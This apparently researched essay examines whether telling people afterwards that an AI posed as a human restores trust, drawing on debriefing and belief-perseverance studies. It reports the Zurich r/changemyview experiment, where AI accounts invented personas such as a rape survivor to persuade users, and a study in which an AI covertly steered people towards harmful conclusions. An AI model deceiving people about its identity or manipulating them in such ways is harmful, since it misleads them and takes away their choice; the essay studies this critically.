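Suspicion does harm even when it is accurate. A customer who correctly thinks that 30 per cent of agents are AIs will have some doubts about every agent, including the 70 per cent who are people. Economists worry about this kind of harm.

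### After an AI admits that it posed as a person

Suppose the customer's next question after talking to the support bot "Anna" goes to an agent called "Mark". The optimists' prediction was mainly about trust in Anna's company, while Kelman's argument is more about trust in Mark, who may work for a different company and may be a person. If Kelman is right, customers should be slower to believe Mark even if they forgive Anna completely. They should also be more inclined to ask him whether he is human and to doubt his answer.

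A test would therefore compare trust in Mark between customers who knew from the start that Anna was an AI and customers who learned it late. Both groups know that companies use AI agents, but only the second has learned from experience that an agent may pose as a person. If the two groups trust Mark equally, Kelman's worry does not apply to this case.

The older experiments suggest that the effect should be stronger if Mark appears in the same kind of chat window than if he answers the phone, and stronger for Anna's own customers than for people who read about her. They also suggest that a general notice that "some of our agents may be automated" should have less effect than learning that this particular agent was automated.

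The two views differ most clearly on how much Anna's company should explain. The optimists expect a fuller explanation to restore more trust. If Brock and Becker's result carries over, a fuller explanation could instead make customers more guarded with Mark, because they would know better what to look for. Both could be true, with the company regaining trust while Mark loses it.

Some companies might conclude that they should never tell customers about Anna. There is a precedent in marketing research, where Toy, Wright and Olsen reported in 1989 that debriefing was rare. They suspected that researchers skipped it to avoid making participants suspicious. Kelman and the economists would conclude instead that the company should not have given Anna a human identity.

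## The view that telling people afterwards comes too late

Suppose Anna's company tells the customer the truth and, as the optimists hope, the customer accepts the explanation, trusts the company as much as before, and is no warier of Mark. But the customer might have preferred to wait for a person, and the company never gave them that choice while they could make it.

On the third view, concealment is wrong because it takes away this choice, and the wrong is complete before anyone discloses anything.

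### Forgiveness is not consent

Um bases this view on a right not to be deceived. People have an interest in knowing what is real, and others should not interfere with that interest unless they have a good reason. Someone may lie to save an innocent person's life, but when nothing that important is at stake, a deception wrongs the person deceived even if it does them no harm.

Um compares deception to taking money, which is borrowing if the owner permits it and stealing if not. An owner who later forgives the thief has still lost the chance to refuse. Similarly, participants can understand, forgive or put up with a deception after a debriefing, but they can no longer decline to take part.

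For similar reasons, Um thinks researchers cannot make up for a planned deception in other ways. Payment can offset a harm, but offering it for a wrong may be a further insult. Thanking people makes little sense if they did not knowingly volunteer. An apology is insincere if the researcher intended all along to deceive people and then apologize. This criticism would apply to a company that drafts its apology before it launches the bot, but not to one that discovers a contractor has been using an unlabelled AI, because Um is writing about planned deception.

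Researchers sometimes reply that most people would not have minded. Um answers that consent has to come from each person. Even if nine customers in ten don't care whether a support agent is an AI, the tenth has not consented, and the company can't tell who that is without asking.

Diana Baumrind, who had criticized Milgram in 1964, made a broader case in *Research Using Intentional Deception* (1985). She argued as a rule-utilitarian, someone who judges a practice by the results of people generally adopting it. She considered the harms to participants, psychology and society when a whole profession permits itself to lie, even if the lie in any single study may seem mild and the result useful. Participants lose some of their right to decide what they take part in, and may come to trust authorities less. She thought a debriefing could relieve distress but would not undo the wrong of denying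 people informed consent.

If deceived participants went on trusting psychologists, Baumrind would have one fewer harm to count, but Um's argument would be unaffected.

### An antidepressant trial

Dowrick, Hughes and colleagues (2007), in *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, asked 14 general practitioners (GPs), eight psychiatrists and five patients who had experienced depression, all in Liverpool, about a proposed trial that would deceive its participants. The trial would separate the effect of an antidepressant from the effect of expecting to get better. Researchers would tell half the patients that they were getting the drug and the other half that they were getting a placebo, but half of each group would actually get the opposite.

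The interviewers described three versions of the trial. In one, patients would learn of the deception only when the trial was over. In another, a consent form would warn them that the researchers had misdescribed some aspects of the study and would explain these at the end. In the third, instead of lying, the researchers would tell each patient that they would probably get the drug or that they would probably get the placebo, and two-thirds of each group would get what they were told to expect.

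The overwhelming majority of the people interviewed rejected the version that revealed the deception only afterwards, even though most did not object to deception in itself. Some mentioned the white lies of everyday life, and only one, a psychiatrist, thought deception in research was always unethical. The version with a warning was the most widely accepted, although the five patients were most willing to join the "probably" version. Two patients and one psychiatrist would have taken part in any of the three versions.

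The first two versions involve the same false statement about the same pills. They differ in whether patients hear beforehand that something is false. This difference was enough to change many interviewees' answers, which fits Um's argument well.

Some of them also expected a loss of trust. One GP said that a doctor who had lied about the trial could not then promise to be honest about the patient's family, because "once it's contaminated its contaminated". But one patient thought that full disclosure at the end "would go some way" towards changing how people felt about the deception.

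These were predictions about an imaginary trial, and only five came from patients. People may overestimate how angry they would be. A depressed person who unknowingly takes a placebo for weeks also has more reason to complain than most customers who unknowingly talk to a support bot.

### Four months on r/changemyview

The best-known field case involves AI directly and took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any commenter who changes their mind. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments.

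From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), explains how the system worked. It picked out new posts and randomly assigned each to one of three treatments:

- In the generic treatment, the AI models saw only the post.
- In the personalized treatment, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments.
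- In the community-aligned treatment, a model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.

Each time, the system generated 16 replies and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. After a delay of at least ten minutes, one of the researchers' accounts posted the winner.

The personalized comments won a delta 18 per cent of the time, the generic ones 17 per cent, and the community-aligned ones 9 per cent. Human commenters won one 3 per cent of the time. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478 for these figures.

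The AI accounts also had an advantage over honest commenters because they could invent a life story to suit the argument. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists personas that include a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed an identity or personal experience. So the draft's figures may partly measure how persuasive it is to lie about oneself.

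The researchers began with 34 accounts. Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that 21 of them were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from other users. The other 13 stayed active. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the total as 1,783 comments, while the moderators estimated about 1,700.

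### The "disclosure step"

On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers wrote to the moderators. They called the message "part of a disclosure step" in a study that the university's review board had approved. They explained what they had tested and why they had concealed the AI, and said they had checked every comment for harm. They apologized for breaking the forum's rules, but thought the topic was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". They also sent a list of the accounts and a link to their draft.

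This was a fairly thorough debriefing, but it went to the moderators and not to the people who had argued with the bots. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and waited for the university's reply before telling the forum on 26 April, 40 days after the researchers' message. They named the 13 accounts that were still active and left the comments up so that users could reread them. Someone who had changed their mind after reading a survivor's story could now find out that a bot had invented it.

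The moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They called the forum "a decidedly human space." They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalized ones without consulting the ethics commission again. They asked the university for a public apology, an internal review and stricter oversight, and wanted the results to stay unpublished.

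Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Lee said Reddit had learned of the experiment only after it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Reddit suspended the accounts on the moderators' list. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit later improved its detection tools, and Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) adds that it did more to verify that users are human.

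The university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate.

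The researchers then decided not to publish. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, they issued a "full and deeply felt apology" and regretted the discomfort they had caused. The university promised to consult online communities before future experiments. It also said that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left before the study began. The researchers were anonymous, which made it hard for users to hold anyone accountable for the deception.

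### Did the forum lose trust?

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the moderators' announcement drew about 1,500 comments, some of them about trust. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" She wondered whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader of the article replied that the trust had been misplaced to begin with.

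Nobody appears to have published an answer to Gilbert's question. Jaidka and Ahmed examined the tactics in the AI comments, not what users did after learning about them. Researchers could compare posts, deltas and accusations of being a bot before and after 26 April 2025. They would also need to look at similar forums, because users everywhere were encountering more AI-written text by then.

The angry comments are poor evidence of how much trust the forum lost. Upset users had more reason to write, and some who stopped trusting the forum may have left without commenting. The experiment also didn't compare late disclosure with the alternatives, since every user heard the same news on the same day.

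### The researchers' defence

The researchers maintained that "an unaware setting was necessary". Earlier studies of AI persuasion mostly took place in artificial settings, often with paid participants. The researchers argued that such studies cannot show how people would respond to a real propagandist's bots, which they would meet without suspecting that anyone was trying to persuade them. They added that people on r/changemyview ask for opposing arguments, and that the research accounts contributed only 10 to 15 posts a day to a forum that averages 7,000 daily posts.

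They also thought the public needed to know about the risk. The draft reports that no user raised concerns that AI had written the accounts' comments. If so, a malicious group could probably have done the same unnoticed, and platforms had good reason to improve their detection. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that the researchers were right about the challenge AI poses but went about their work the wrong way.

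The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using downloaded discussions from the forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. But downloaded discussions can't show whether someone will change their mind in a live exchange with an AI, which the field experiment could test. Still, the researchers did not need an AI to pose as a rape survivor to find out whether unlabelled AI arguments persuade people. They could have barred the models from claiming any identity or experience, so that the only thing concealed was that an AI had written the arguments.

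Um's position is compatible with the argument from social value, because an important enough purpose can override the right not to be deceived. But a good purpose does not count as consent, and at most justifies going ahead without it.

The decision not to publish complicates this defence, because if people were deceived to gain knowledge, withholding the results reduces the benefit of having deceived them. The moderators worried instead that publication would encourage other researchers to deceive people in the same way.

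### Asking beforehand

Researchers can ask people to consent to deception without revealing what it will be. The bioethicists Dave Wendler and Franklin Miller call this "authorized deception", and the consent form in the second version of the antidepressant trial used their wording. Um finds the idea promising but thinks the consent is too general, because people don't know what they will be deceived about.

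Um suggests being more specific. Researchers can list the possibilities without revealing which applies, such as by telling patients that a pill may be a drug or sugar. Or they can name the subject on which they may deceive people, as poker players accept bluffing about cards but not hiding a card up a sleeve. A support chat could open with "You may be talking to a person or an AI". Customers who object to an AI could then leave, and the company would not have lied to anyone.

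The usual objection to warning people is that they then behave differently. Some of the people interviewed in Liverpool thought that patients would guess the deception. But in the conformity experiments described earlier, vague warnings mostly left behaviour unchanged. A notice on r/changemyview that some accounts might be AI could therefore have changed users' behaviour less than the researchers feared, though four months of reading under a warning is different from an hour in a laboratory.

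If a warning does not change how people behave, however, they may not have taken it in, and then their consent means little. Researchers could check by having a separate group read the notice and then asking them what they thought they had agreed to.

Other studies on Reddit have involved moderators from the start. *Thread With Caution* (2022) tested a tool for calming tense discussions on r/changemyview itself. Its researchers first got the moderators' agreement and helped them write a public announcement, where users could sign up or raise concerns. *AppealMod* (2023) tested a new process for banned r/pics users who wanted to return. The users did not know about the experiment, but the moderators gave what the researchers called "proxy consent" for them.

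Proxy consent would not satisfy Um, who wants each person to decide, but it lets someone outside the research team refuse. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators of r/changemyview without alerting any users, and the moderators say they would have refused. Informing every user might have been impractical, but that does not explain why the researchers did not ask the moderators.

### Permission for what happens next

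People still have some decisions to make after a deception. Um points out that withdrawing their data does not give participants back the option of not taking part. But a conversation with an AI may leave a transcript that its operator can keep, publish or use to train another model, and the person can still refuse those uses. It is too late for Anna's company to ask whether the customer wants to discuss their finances with a machine, but it can still ask whether they want the conversation deleted.

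The people whose posts the Zurich researchers used could have had a similar choice about their own exchanges. Instead, the moderators asked the researchers, on behalf of the whole forum, not to publish. When the researchers eventually agreed, the forum regained some control over what happened to the results, but any users who wanted the paper published had no say in that either.

### Wronged and still trusting

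People can be wronged without minding it. Um's example is a servile person who believes they have no rights, but whose rights others can still violate. So Milgram may have wronged his participants even though most were glad to have taken part. For the same reason, Um's argument does not imply that people will be upset or less trusting when they learn the truth.

Trust also depends on more than whether someone has wronged us. MacGregor told Ho that the experiment had left him feeling violated, but he thought the researchers were well-meaning. People may also distrust a clearly labelled AI that has never deceived them if it keeps making mistakes.

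*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants dealt with an AI agent that had a hidden incentive. An interface exposed the agent's manipulative tactics to some participants, who rated its good intentions at 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 in the control group. Even after both groups learned the agent's true incentive at the debriefing, the control group rated its advice more highly. That group had less protection from the manipulation, so its greater trust can hardly show that the agent had wronged it less.

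General trust in AI fell in both groups between the start of the study and the end of the debriefing. But both groups had met a manipulative agent, so this result cannot separate the effect of the debriefing from that of the manipulation.

In the three-group comparison, Um's argument implies nothing about the deception penalty, U − L. Even if late disclosure returned trust to U, the concealment would still have been wrong on Um's view. Baumrind's argument implies some loss of trust, at least if deception becomes a general practice, and here she largely agrees with Kelman.

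If Um is right, and people notice the lost choice and hold it against the deceiver, the deception penalty should be largest among people who would have refused to talk to an AI. To test this, researchers could ask participants weeks before the experiment, among other questions, whether they would refuse to talk to an AI, and later calculate U − L separately for those who would refuse and those who would not mind.

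However, the comparison as described cannot measure the lost choice, because everyone has to complete the same conversation, and even people who know from the start that their partner is an AI can't leave. An experimenter could let participants in both groups leave and count how many do. Suppose 20 out of 100 leave when told at the start that they are talking to an AI, and only 5 out of 100 leave when they believe it is a person. Then concealment kept about 15 people in every 100 in a conversation they would otherwise have left. Laws that require disclosure at the start protect this choice, and a trust rating taken afterwards would not show that people had lost it.

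## Whether the truth undoes what the deception led people to believe

A trust rating would also not measure what the deception led people to believe. Suppose Anna, the support bot, told a customer that the premium plan had halved her phone bill, and the customer signed up. When the company later admits that Anna is an AI, the customer can work out that Anna never had a phone bill. They may trust the company less and still think the premium plan is good value.

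Dehoaxing is supposed to correct the false beliefs that a deception creates. The optimists' case depends on this, because a debriefing that leaves people with a false belief has not undone the deception, even if they hardly resent it. Psychologists have tested dehoaxing since the 1960s, and the results are less reassuring than the surveys of how participants feel.

### Test scores that people went on believing

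In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave false test results to 60 female high-school students and, in a second experiment, to 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The experimenters told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, and later explained that they had chosen the results at random before the test began.

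This was an outcome debriefing, which tells people only that the information was false. Participants who had "succeeded" still rated their ability more highly than those who had "failed", and expected to do better in future, even though nobody had learned anything about their real performance. Psychologists use the term belief perseverance for cases like this, where a belief survives after the evidence for it has been shown to be false.

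In the second experiment, observers watched the test and overheard the debriefing, and they too kept their first impressions of the participant's ability. Hurt pride therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the observers' own abilities weren't being tested.

Ross and colleagues gave some participants a process debriefing instead, which also explained how a first impression can outlast the evidence for it. This generally removed participants' false beliefs about themselves. In an outcome debriefing, Anna's company would tell the customer that Anna was an AI and had made up the phone bill. In a process debriefing, the company would add that the customer may still like the premium plan, because they have probably thought of other reasons for it since.

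Part of the problem may be that the correction was incomplete. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (Miketta and Friese, 2024) describes a later study by McFarland, Cheam and Buehler in which participants also received false results on a suicide-note test. A standard debriefing told them that the results were false. A "revised outcome debriefing", which added that the test was not a real test of anything, removed more of the false belief. People who heard only that their score was false could still think they had taken a genuine test of sensitivity and had some idea how it went.

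### Explanations that outlive the evidence

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, proposed that beliefs persist because people find explanations for what they have been told. A student who hears that she is good at recognising real suicide notes may remember that her friends often confide in her. After the experimenter withdraws the result, that memory still seems to show that she is sensitive.

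To test this, Anderson and colleagues recruited 70 Stanford undergraduates. Most of them read about two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful, and saw how each had answered a questionnaire about taking risks. The successful firefighter was the bolder one for half of these students and the more cautious one for the rest. Each of them wrote a page explaining the pattern. The researchers then told two-thirds of them that the pattern was made up, that other students had seen the opposite one, and that the researchers themselves did not know which was true.

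Students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option. Among those who had not been told the truth, students who had read about a bold success expected good firefighters to choose it more often than bad ones, by an average of 52 percentage points. Students who had read about a cautious success expected good firefighters to choose it less often, by 14 points, so the two groups were 66 points apart. Among debriefed students, the bold-success group still expected good firefighters to choose it more often, by 36 points, and the cautious-success group expected them to choose it less often, by 1 point. More than half of the gap, 37 points, therefore remained, even though the debriefing had left the students no reason to disagree.

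In a second experiment, Anderson and colleagues asked only some students to write an explanation. The results suggested that explaining the pattern helped the belief persist. In 1979, Fleming and Arrowood had given people a distracting task after false feedback. The distraction kept their beliefs from persisting, presumably because they had less chance to think of reasons why the feedback was true.

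If this account is right, delay should make an AI's disclosure less effective. The Zurich researchers' bots changed the minds of r/changemyview users, some of whom learned about the bots only months later. Those users had plenty of time to find their own reasons for their new opinions.

However, people may have been right to keep some of those opinions. Anderson and colleagues invented all their evidence so that a reasonable person would clearly have to stop relying on it once it was withdrawn. An argument about tax policy is no weaker because an AI wrote it, but a survivor's story is worthless as testimony if the survivor never existed. Researchers who found that users' opinions had not changed after the disclosure would have to separate these cases before calling the result perseverance.

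### Naming the falsehood

Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, tested the kind of debriefing that ethics boards usually recommend. In their first study, 373 undergraduates watched a 45-second video in which a thief steals a wallet from a man's bag while a woman in a grey jacket shouts at him. Most of the students then answered questions that contained false details, such as "the woman in the red jacket" or a stolen camera. A research assistant told them in person that the study had contained misinformation and explained why.

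About five days later, 75 per cent of the misled students who had at first said the jacket was red said so again. For the stolen camera, the figure was 63 per cent. But the study had no group that was misled and never debriefed, so it could not show whether the debriefing had helped.

Greenspan and Loftus added such a group in a second study, which 439 students took online. Other students read either the usual debriefing or a longer one that explained how memory errors happen and assured them that they are normal. The longer version also named one of the two falsehoods, the stolen camera, but not the other, the jacket.

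| Misled students who repeated their false answer about a week later | No debriefing | Usual debriefing | Longer debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen camera (named in the longer debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Red jacket (not named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

For the jacket, students who read either debriefing did little better than students who read none. The longer debriefing explained how false memories arise, but students still did not apply the explanation to a false memory that nobody had pointed out. Ross and colleagues got a more hopeful result from process debriefing, though their participants knew which belief was in question. Greenspan and Loftus did not test naming the camera in an otherwise ordinary debriefing, so the general explanation may also have contributed.

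The students could not tell which debriefing had worked. They rated the usual and the longer version equally on how well each explained what had really happened, with an average of 4.4 on a five-point scale. So participants who call a debriefing adequate, as some did in Smith and Richardson's study, may be right about how it was conducted and still believe something false.

### A childhood memory that never happened

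A careful debriefing can remove a much more personal false belief. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, persuaded many of their 123 participants that they had got lost in a shopping centre at age five. The researchers asked a relative, usually the mother, about family shopping trips and used the details to write a convincing story. They presented it alongside three true childhood events and asked participants about all four in two interviews, a week or two apart.

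By the end of the second interview, 17 people said they remembered getting lost, and another 64 did not remember it but believed it had happened. The interviewer then told them one of the four events was false and asked them to guess which. After revealing the answer, the interviewer explained slowly and sympathetically who had invented the story and why, and how memory can be distorted.

Only eight people still believed the story immediately afterwards. Three days later, another researcher sent a follow-up survey, in case people had been agreeing with the interviewer out of politeness. Of the 101 who replied, eight believed the event had happened.

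Memories faded more slowly than beliefs. Just after the debriefing, thirteen people still remembered getting lost, but only four of them also believed it had happened. Psychologists call what the other nine had "nonbelieved memories". The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget had one of his nanny fighting off a kidnapper when he was a child. He could still picture the attack after he learned that she had made it up. People whose false memories were clearer and easier to recall were more likely to keep them.

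The people who went on believing the story evidently trusted the interviewer who corrected them, since none of them thought the interviewer was lying about having invented it. Some thought their relative had forgotten a real incident, which is possible, since small children do get lost in shops. Another said that talking about the memory so much had made it feel real.

Greene and colleagues did not compare their debriefing with any other, so they cannot say which part of it worked. Hearing the truth from a person is probably not enough, because a research assistant read the debriefing aloud in Greenspan and Loftus's first study. But Greene's interviewers said exactly which event was false and where it had come from. They also knew that they had invented it, whereas a company could not always be sure that its AI had invented a claim.

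Debriefing may even help people resist falsehoods they have not yet seen. *Fool me twice* (Murphy, Loftus and colleagues, 2020) compared 630 people who had been shown invented political news in a study six months earlier with 474 new recruits. According to Greenspan and Loftus, the debriefed participants were less likely to fall for other fake stories. In this case, what Kelman might have called suspicion made people more accurate.

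### Left out by a computer

Miketta and Friese studied a deception that closely resembles concealing an AI. They asked 85 students, and then another 92, to play Cyberball, an online game in which three players throw a ball to each other. The students thought the other two players were students at other universities, but a computer script controlled both. In one condition the script threw the student a fair share of the balls, and in the other it threw the student two at the start and none for the rest of the four-minute game.

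Some students reported their mood before the debriefing and others afterwards. The debriefing was the "revised" kind that had worked well for false test results. Students learned that the other players and their universities did not exist, and that the computer had excluded or included each student at random. They had to confirm that they understood this before continuing.

Learning the truth made little difference to how the students felt. Across the two studies, students whom the script excluded scored 0.65 standard deviations lower on positive mood than included students, both before and after the debriefing. The difference in negative mood was 0.77 before and 0.67 after. In the second study, 52 students answered a further questionnaire, half of them within about 11 hours. The excluded students were still thinking about the game more than the included students and felt worse about it.

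The samples were small, so the researchers may have missed a moderate benefit. Nearly half of the second group also skipped the later questionnaire. It is still striking that students confirmed in writing that nobody had excluded them but felt no measurably better.

One reason may be that the hurt never depended on the false belief. Miketta and Friese cite an earlier study in which Zadro and colleagues told players beforehand that they would be playing with a computer. Being left out still upset them about as much as it upset players who thought they were playing with people. Believing the other players were human therefore caused little of the hurt, and an honest label would not have prevented it. Someone whose companion app suddenly starts replying coldly may likewise feel rejected whether they learn that it is an AI on the first day, on the last day or never.

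So a debriefing can correct a belief only if it identifies that belief, and it can relieve a feeling only if the feeling depends on that belief. The shopping-centre debriefing told people which single event had been invented, so they had little reason to go on believing in it. The usual misinformation debriefing left students to work out for themselves which of their memories were false. The Cyberball debriefing was complete and clear, but the belief it corrected may not have been causing the distress.

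### An adviser with a hidden motive

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment on these questions with a modern chatbot. The 488 participants each asked an AI for advice on a topic they were fairly unsure about, such as how far to trust companies with their data. The researchers had instructed the AI to push each person towards a harmful conclusion without revealing that it had an agenda. For example, it might favour high-risk decisions when someone asked about managing money.

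After the AI's third reply, 238 participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled each manipulative reply, which participants could open to see the tactic and the motive behind it. The other 250 received no warnings. Everyone sent seven to ten messages.

Participants rated how true they thought the AI's target claim was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Unwarned participants moved 15.3 points towards the claim, and warned participants moved 3.3 points. Both groups also became about 11 points more confident in their opinions.

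After the debriefing had revealed the hidden incentive to everyone, the unwarned group still thought better of the advice, but how much better depended on the question. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were:

| Rating of the advice | Warned, before debriefing | Unwarned, before debriefing | Warned, after debriefing | Unwarned, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was accurate | 3.76 | 4.91 | 3.15 | 3.93 |
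| It was biased | 5.55 | 4.30 | 5.85 | 5.28 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 3.23 | 4.24 | 2.81 | 3.63 |

The debriefing closed more than half of the gap between warned and unwarned participants on bias, from 1.25 points to 0.57. It closed about a third of the gap on accuracy, but only about a fifth of the gap on whether people planned to act on the advice, from 1.01 points to 0.82. Unwarned participants readily accepted that the adviser had been slanted, but this changed their plans much less. Even after the debriefing, they were more willing to follow the advice than warned participants had been before it. On all five questions about the advice, the two groups still differed by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations.

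There are other ways to explain this. The warned group learned about the manipulation earlier, but it also got far more detail, including labels on particular sentences and a running summary. A debriefing that went through the conversation line by line might have worked just as well. Participants had also rated the same advice a few minutes earlier, and some may have stayed close to their first answers to avoid seeming inconsistent.

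More importantly, the researchers did not ask about the target claim again after the debriefing. They showed that the advice kept some of its credibility, but not how much of the 15-point shift survived.

The AI also concealed something different from what Anna and the bots on r/changemyview concealed. Everyone knew from the start that they were talking to an AI, but not what its motive was. A hidden motive is arguably a better reason to doubt advice than a hidden identity, because an adviser who wants to steer people to a harmful conclusion has probably chosen its arguments to suit. If people still put some trust in the advice after learning of such a motive, learning only that the adviser was an AI may change their opinion of the advice less. But people who relied on a supposed human's personal experience would lose that basis for their belief, which the participants here never had.

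### Less trust in the agent, the same decision

Late disclosure can therefore lower people's trust in an agent without undoing what the agent persuaded them to think or do. Anna's customer may never believe Anna again but still keep the premium plan, because they have thought of other reasons for it or because cancelling is a nuisance. The company would then still receive the monthly payments, and it could rename the bot that the customer no longer trusts.

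Such a company has less reason to fear disclosure than a trust survey would suggest. It could choose to disclose once the sale is secure, and take credit for honesty. The statement "Anna is an AI" would be true, but the customer would still have to realize that the story about the phone bill must be false, much as students given the usual debriefing had to realize for themselves that the jacket was not red.

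The three-group comparison can detect this if researchers also ask what people think of the premium plan. The benchmark should again be the group that knew from the start, because an Anna that is openly an AI might also persuade some customers with honest arguments about price. If customers who learn late still favour the plan more than that group does, the concealment continues to affect their opinion of it. That could happen even if both groups trusted the company equally.

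## Whether distrust lasts and spreads once people know

Anna's customer may keep the premium plan but still be slow to believe the next agent who writes to them. Kelman and the economists expect that wariness to last and to extend to people who had nothing to do with Anna. The optimists expect a considerate explanation to prevent most of it. A questionnaire on the day of the debriefing can't show which side is right, because they disagree about how people will behave weeks later and toward someone else.

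### A computer posing as a partner

The closest laboratory match to a concealed AI is an experiment by Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), economists who were testing their profession's ban on deception. They recruited 261 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of California, Berkeley. All of them expected to play a game with another person, but 129 played with a computer and learned this only afterwards.

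The game was a trust game, in which one player, the trustor, starts each round with $20 and sends any part of it to the other, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee then returns as much or as little as they like. If the trustor sends all $20, the trustee has $60, and returning half leaves both players with $30. But the trustee can also keep everything, so sending money is a risk. At Berkeley, each pair played two practice rounds and four real ones without learning who the other was. Each player then received their earnings from one of the real rounds, chosen at random, plus $5.

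The researchers first ran three honest sessions and programmed the computer to imitate the people in them, with five styles of play as trustor and three as trustee. A computer trustor that got back less than it had sent never sent anything again, because real players had reacted this way. The imitation seems to have worked, so the two groups had similar experiences until the disclosure. Trustors sent an average of $14.59 to a computer and $13.33 to a person, a difference that was not statistically significant, and trustees in both groups returned about 41 per cent of what they received.

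While players waited about 15 minutes for their cheques, the researchers told the deceived group that their partner had been a computer and that the research had required this, but gave no further details. They asked these players to sign a second consent form allowing the use of their data, and everyone signed. This debriefing was much less detailed than Athabasca's notes recommend, and probably close to what a company would put in a follow-up email.

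Two to three weeks later, all 261 people got an email from a different researcher, inviting them to a new experiment with a $10 bonus. Those who came played three games, with deceived and undeceived people in the same sessions:

- In the dictator game, a player divides $20 between themselves and an anonymous person who has no say in the matter.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 15 and leaves the other with 1.
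- In the gambling task, a player chooses ten times between a safer lottery and a riskier one.

Earlier studies had found that people give and cooperate less when they think their partner is a computer. Jamison and colleagues therefore expected the deceived players to suspect another hidden computer and be less generous in the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. They included the gambles as a check, since these involved no partner and both groups should have made the same choices.

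| | Deceived, then told | Never deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Returned for the second experiment | 51% | 58% |
| Women who returned | 43% | 66% |
| Men who returned | 65% | 48% |
| Average amount kept in the dictator game | $14.92 | $14.58 |
| Defected in the prisoner's dilemma | 68% | 65% |
| Made inconsistent gambling choices | 14% | 3% |

The results were almost the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Deceived players gave and cooperated about as much as the others, even though these were the games where a hidden computer should have worried them. The clearest difference was in the gambles. The riskier lottery gets steadily better over the ten choices, so a player who understands the task and cares about the money should switch from safe to risky once and stay there. Nine of the 65 deceived players switched back and forth, compared with two of the other 77.

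Jamison and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that deceived players no longer took the research seriously. Alternatively, they suggested, people who had not really understood the deception may have been both more willing to come back and more likely to misunderstand the gambles.

The difference in overall return rates was not significant, but the rate fell a lot among women and rose among men. It is hard to see why the sexes would react in opposite ways.

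### How much of the Berkeley result is chance

Jamison and colleagues compared many subgroups, and twenty comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about one false positive by chance. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With seven comparisons, a result counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one as large less than about 0.7 per cent of the time.

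The women's lower return rate was the only comparison of return rates by sex and style of play that passed this stricter test. The only difference in play that passed was the inconsistent gambling of deceived women, and only at a looser threshold of 10 per cent. The overall gap of 14 per cent to 3 per cent did not pass. The researchers warned that the correction may be too strict here because the outcomes are related to one another. Even so, the women's return rate is the only result that warrants much confidence.

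There is weaker evidence that deception may put people off coming back mainly when they have also had a poor result, in which case a company that conceals its AI might lose mainly its dissatisfied customers. Players were paid for one randomly drawn round, and they generally earned less if it was the final one, because trustees returned little when there was no later round to protect. Among players paid for the final round, 40 per cent of the deceived came back, compared with 62 per cent of the undeceived. Among players paid for an earlier round, the figures were 56 and 57 per cent. Deceived trustees whose partners had sent them little were also less likely to come back than undeceived trustees whose partners had sent equally little.

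Jamison and colleagues suggest that the unlucky players began to suspect further lies, such as that the experimenters had picked the worst round on purpose or programmed the computer to be mean. Neither was true, and none of these differences survives the correction. But a customer might reason the same way. Someone who got a refund from Anna has little reason to go back over the conversation, while someone she refused may wonder, on learning that she was an AI, whether the company had built her to refuse. Unlike the players' suspicions, this one could be correct.

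### Two missing groups

The Berkeley experiment compared people who were deceived and later told with people who were never deceived. It had no group that was deceived and never told, so it can't show directly whether the disclosure did any damage. But the computer played like a person, so players who never learned the truth would have had little reason to behave differently from players with a human partner. This suggests indirectly that the women stayed away because of what they learned while waiting for their cheques. Some of them may have guessed during the game, though, and the researchers didn't ask whether they had.

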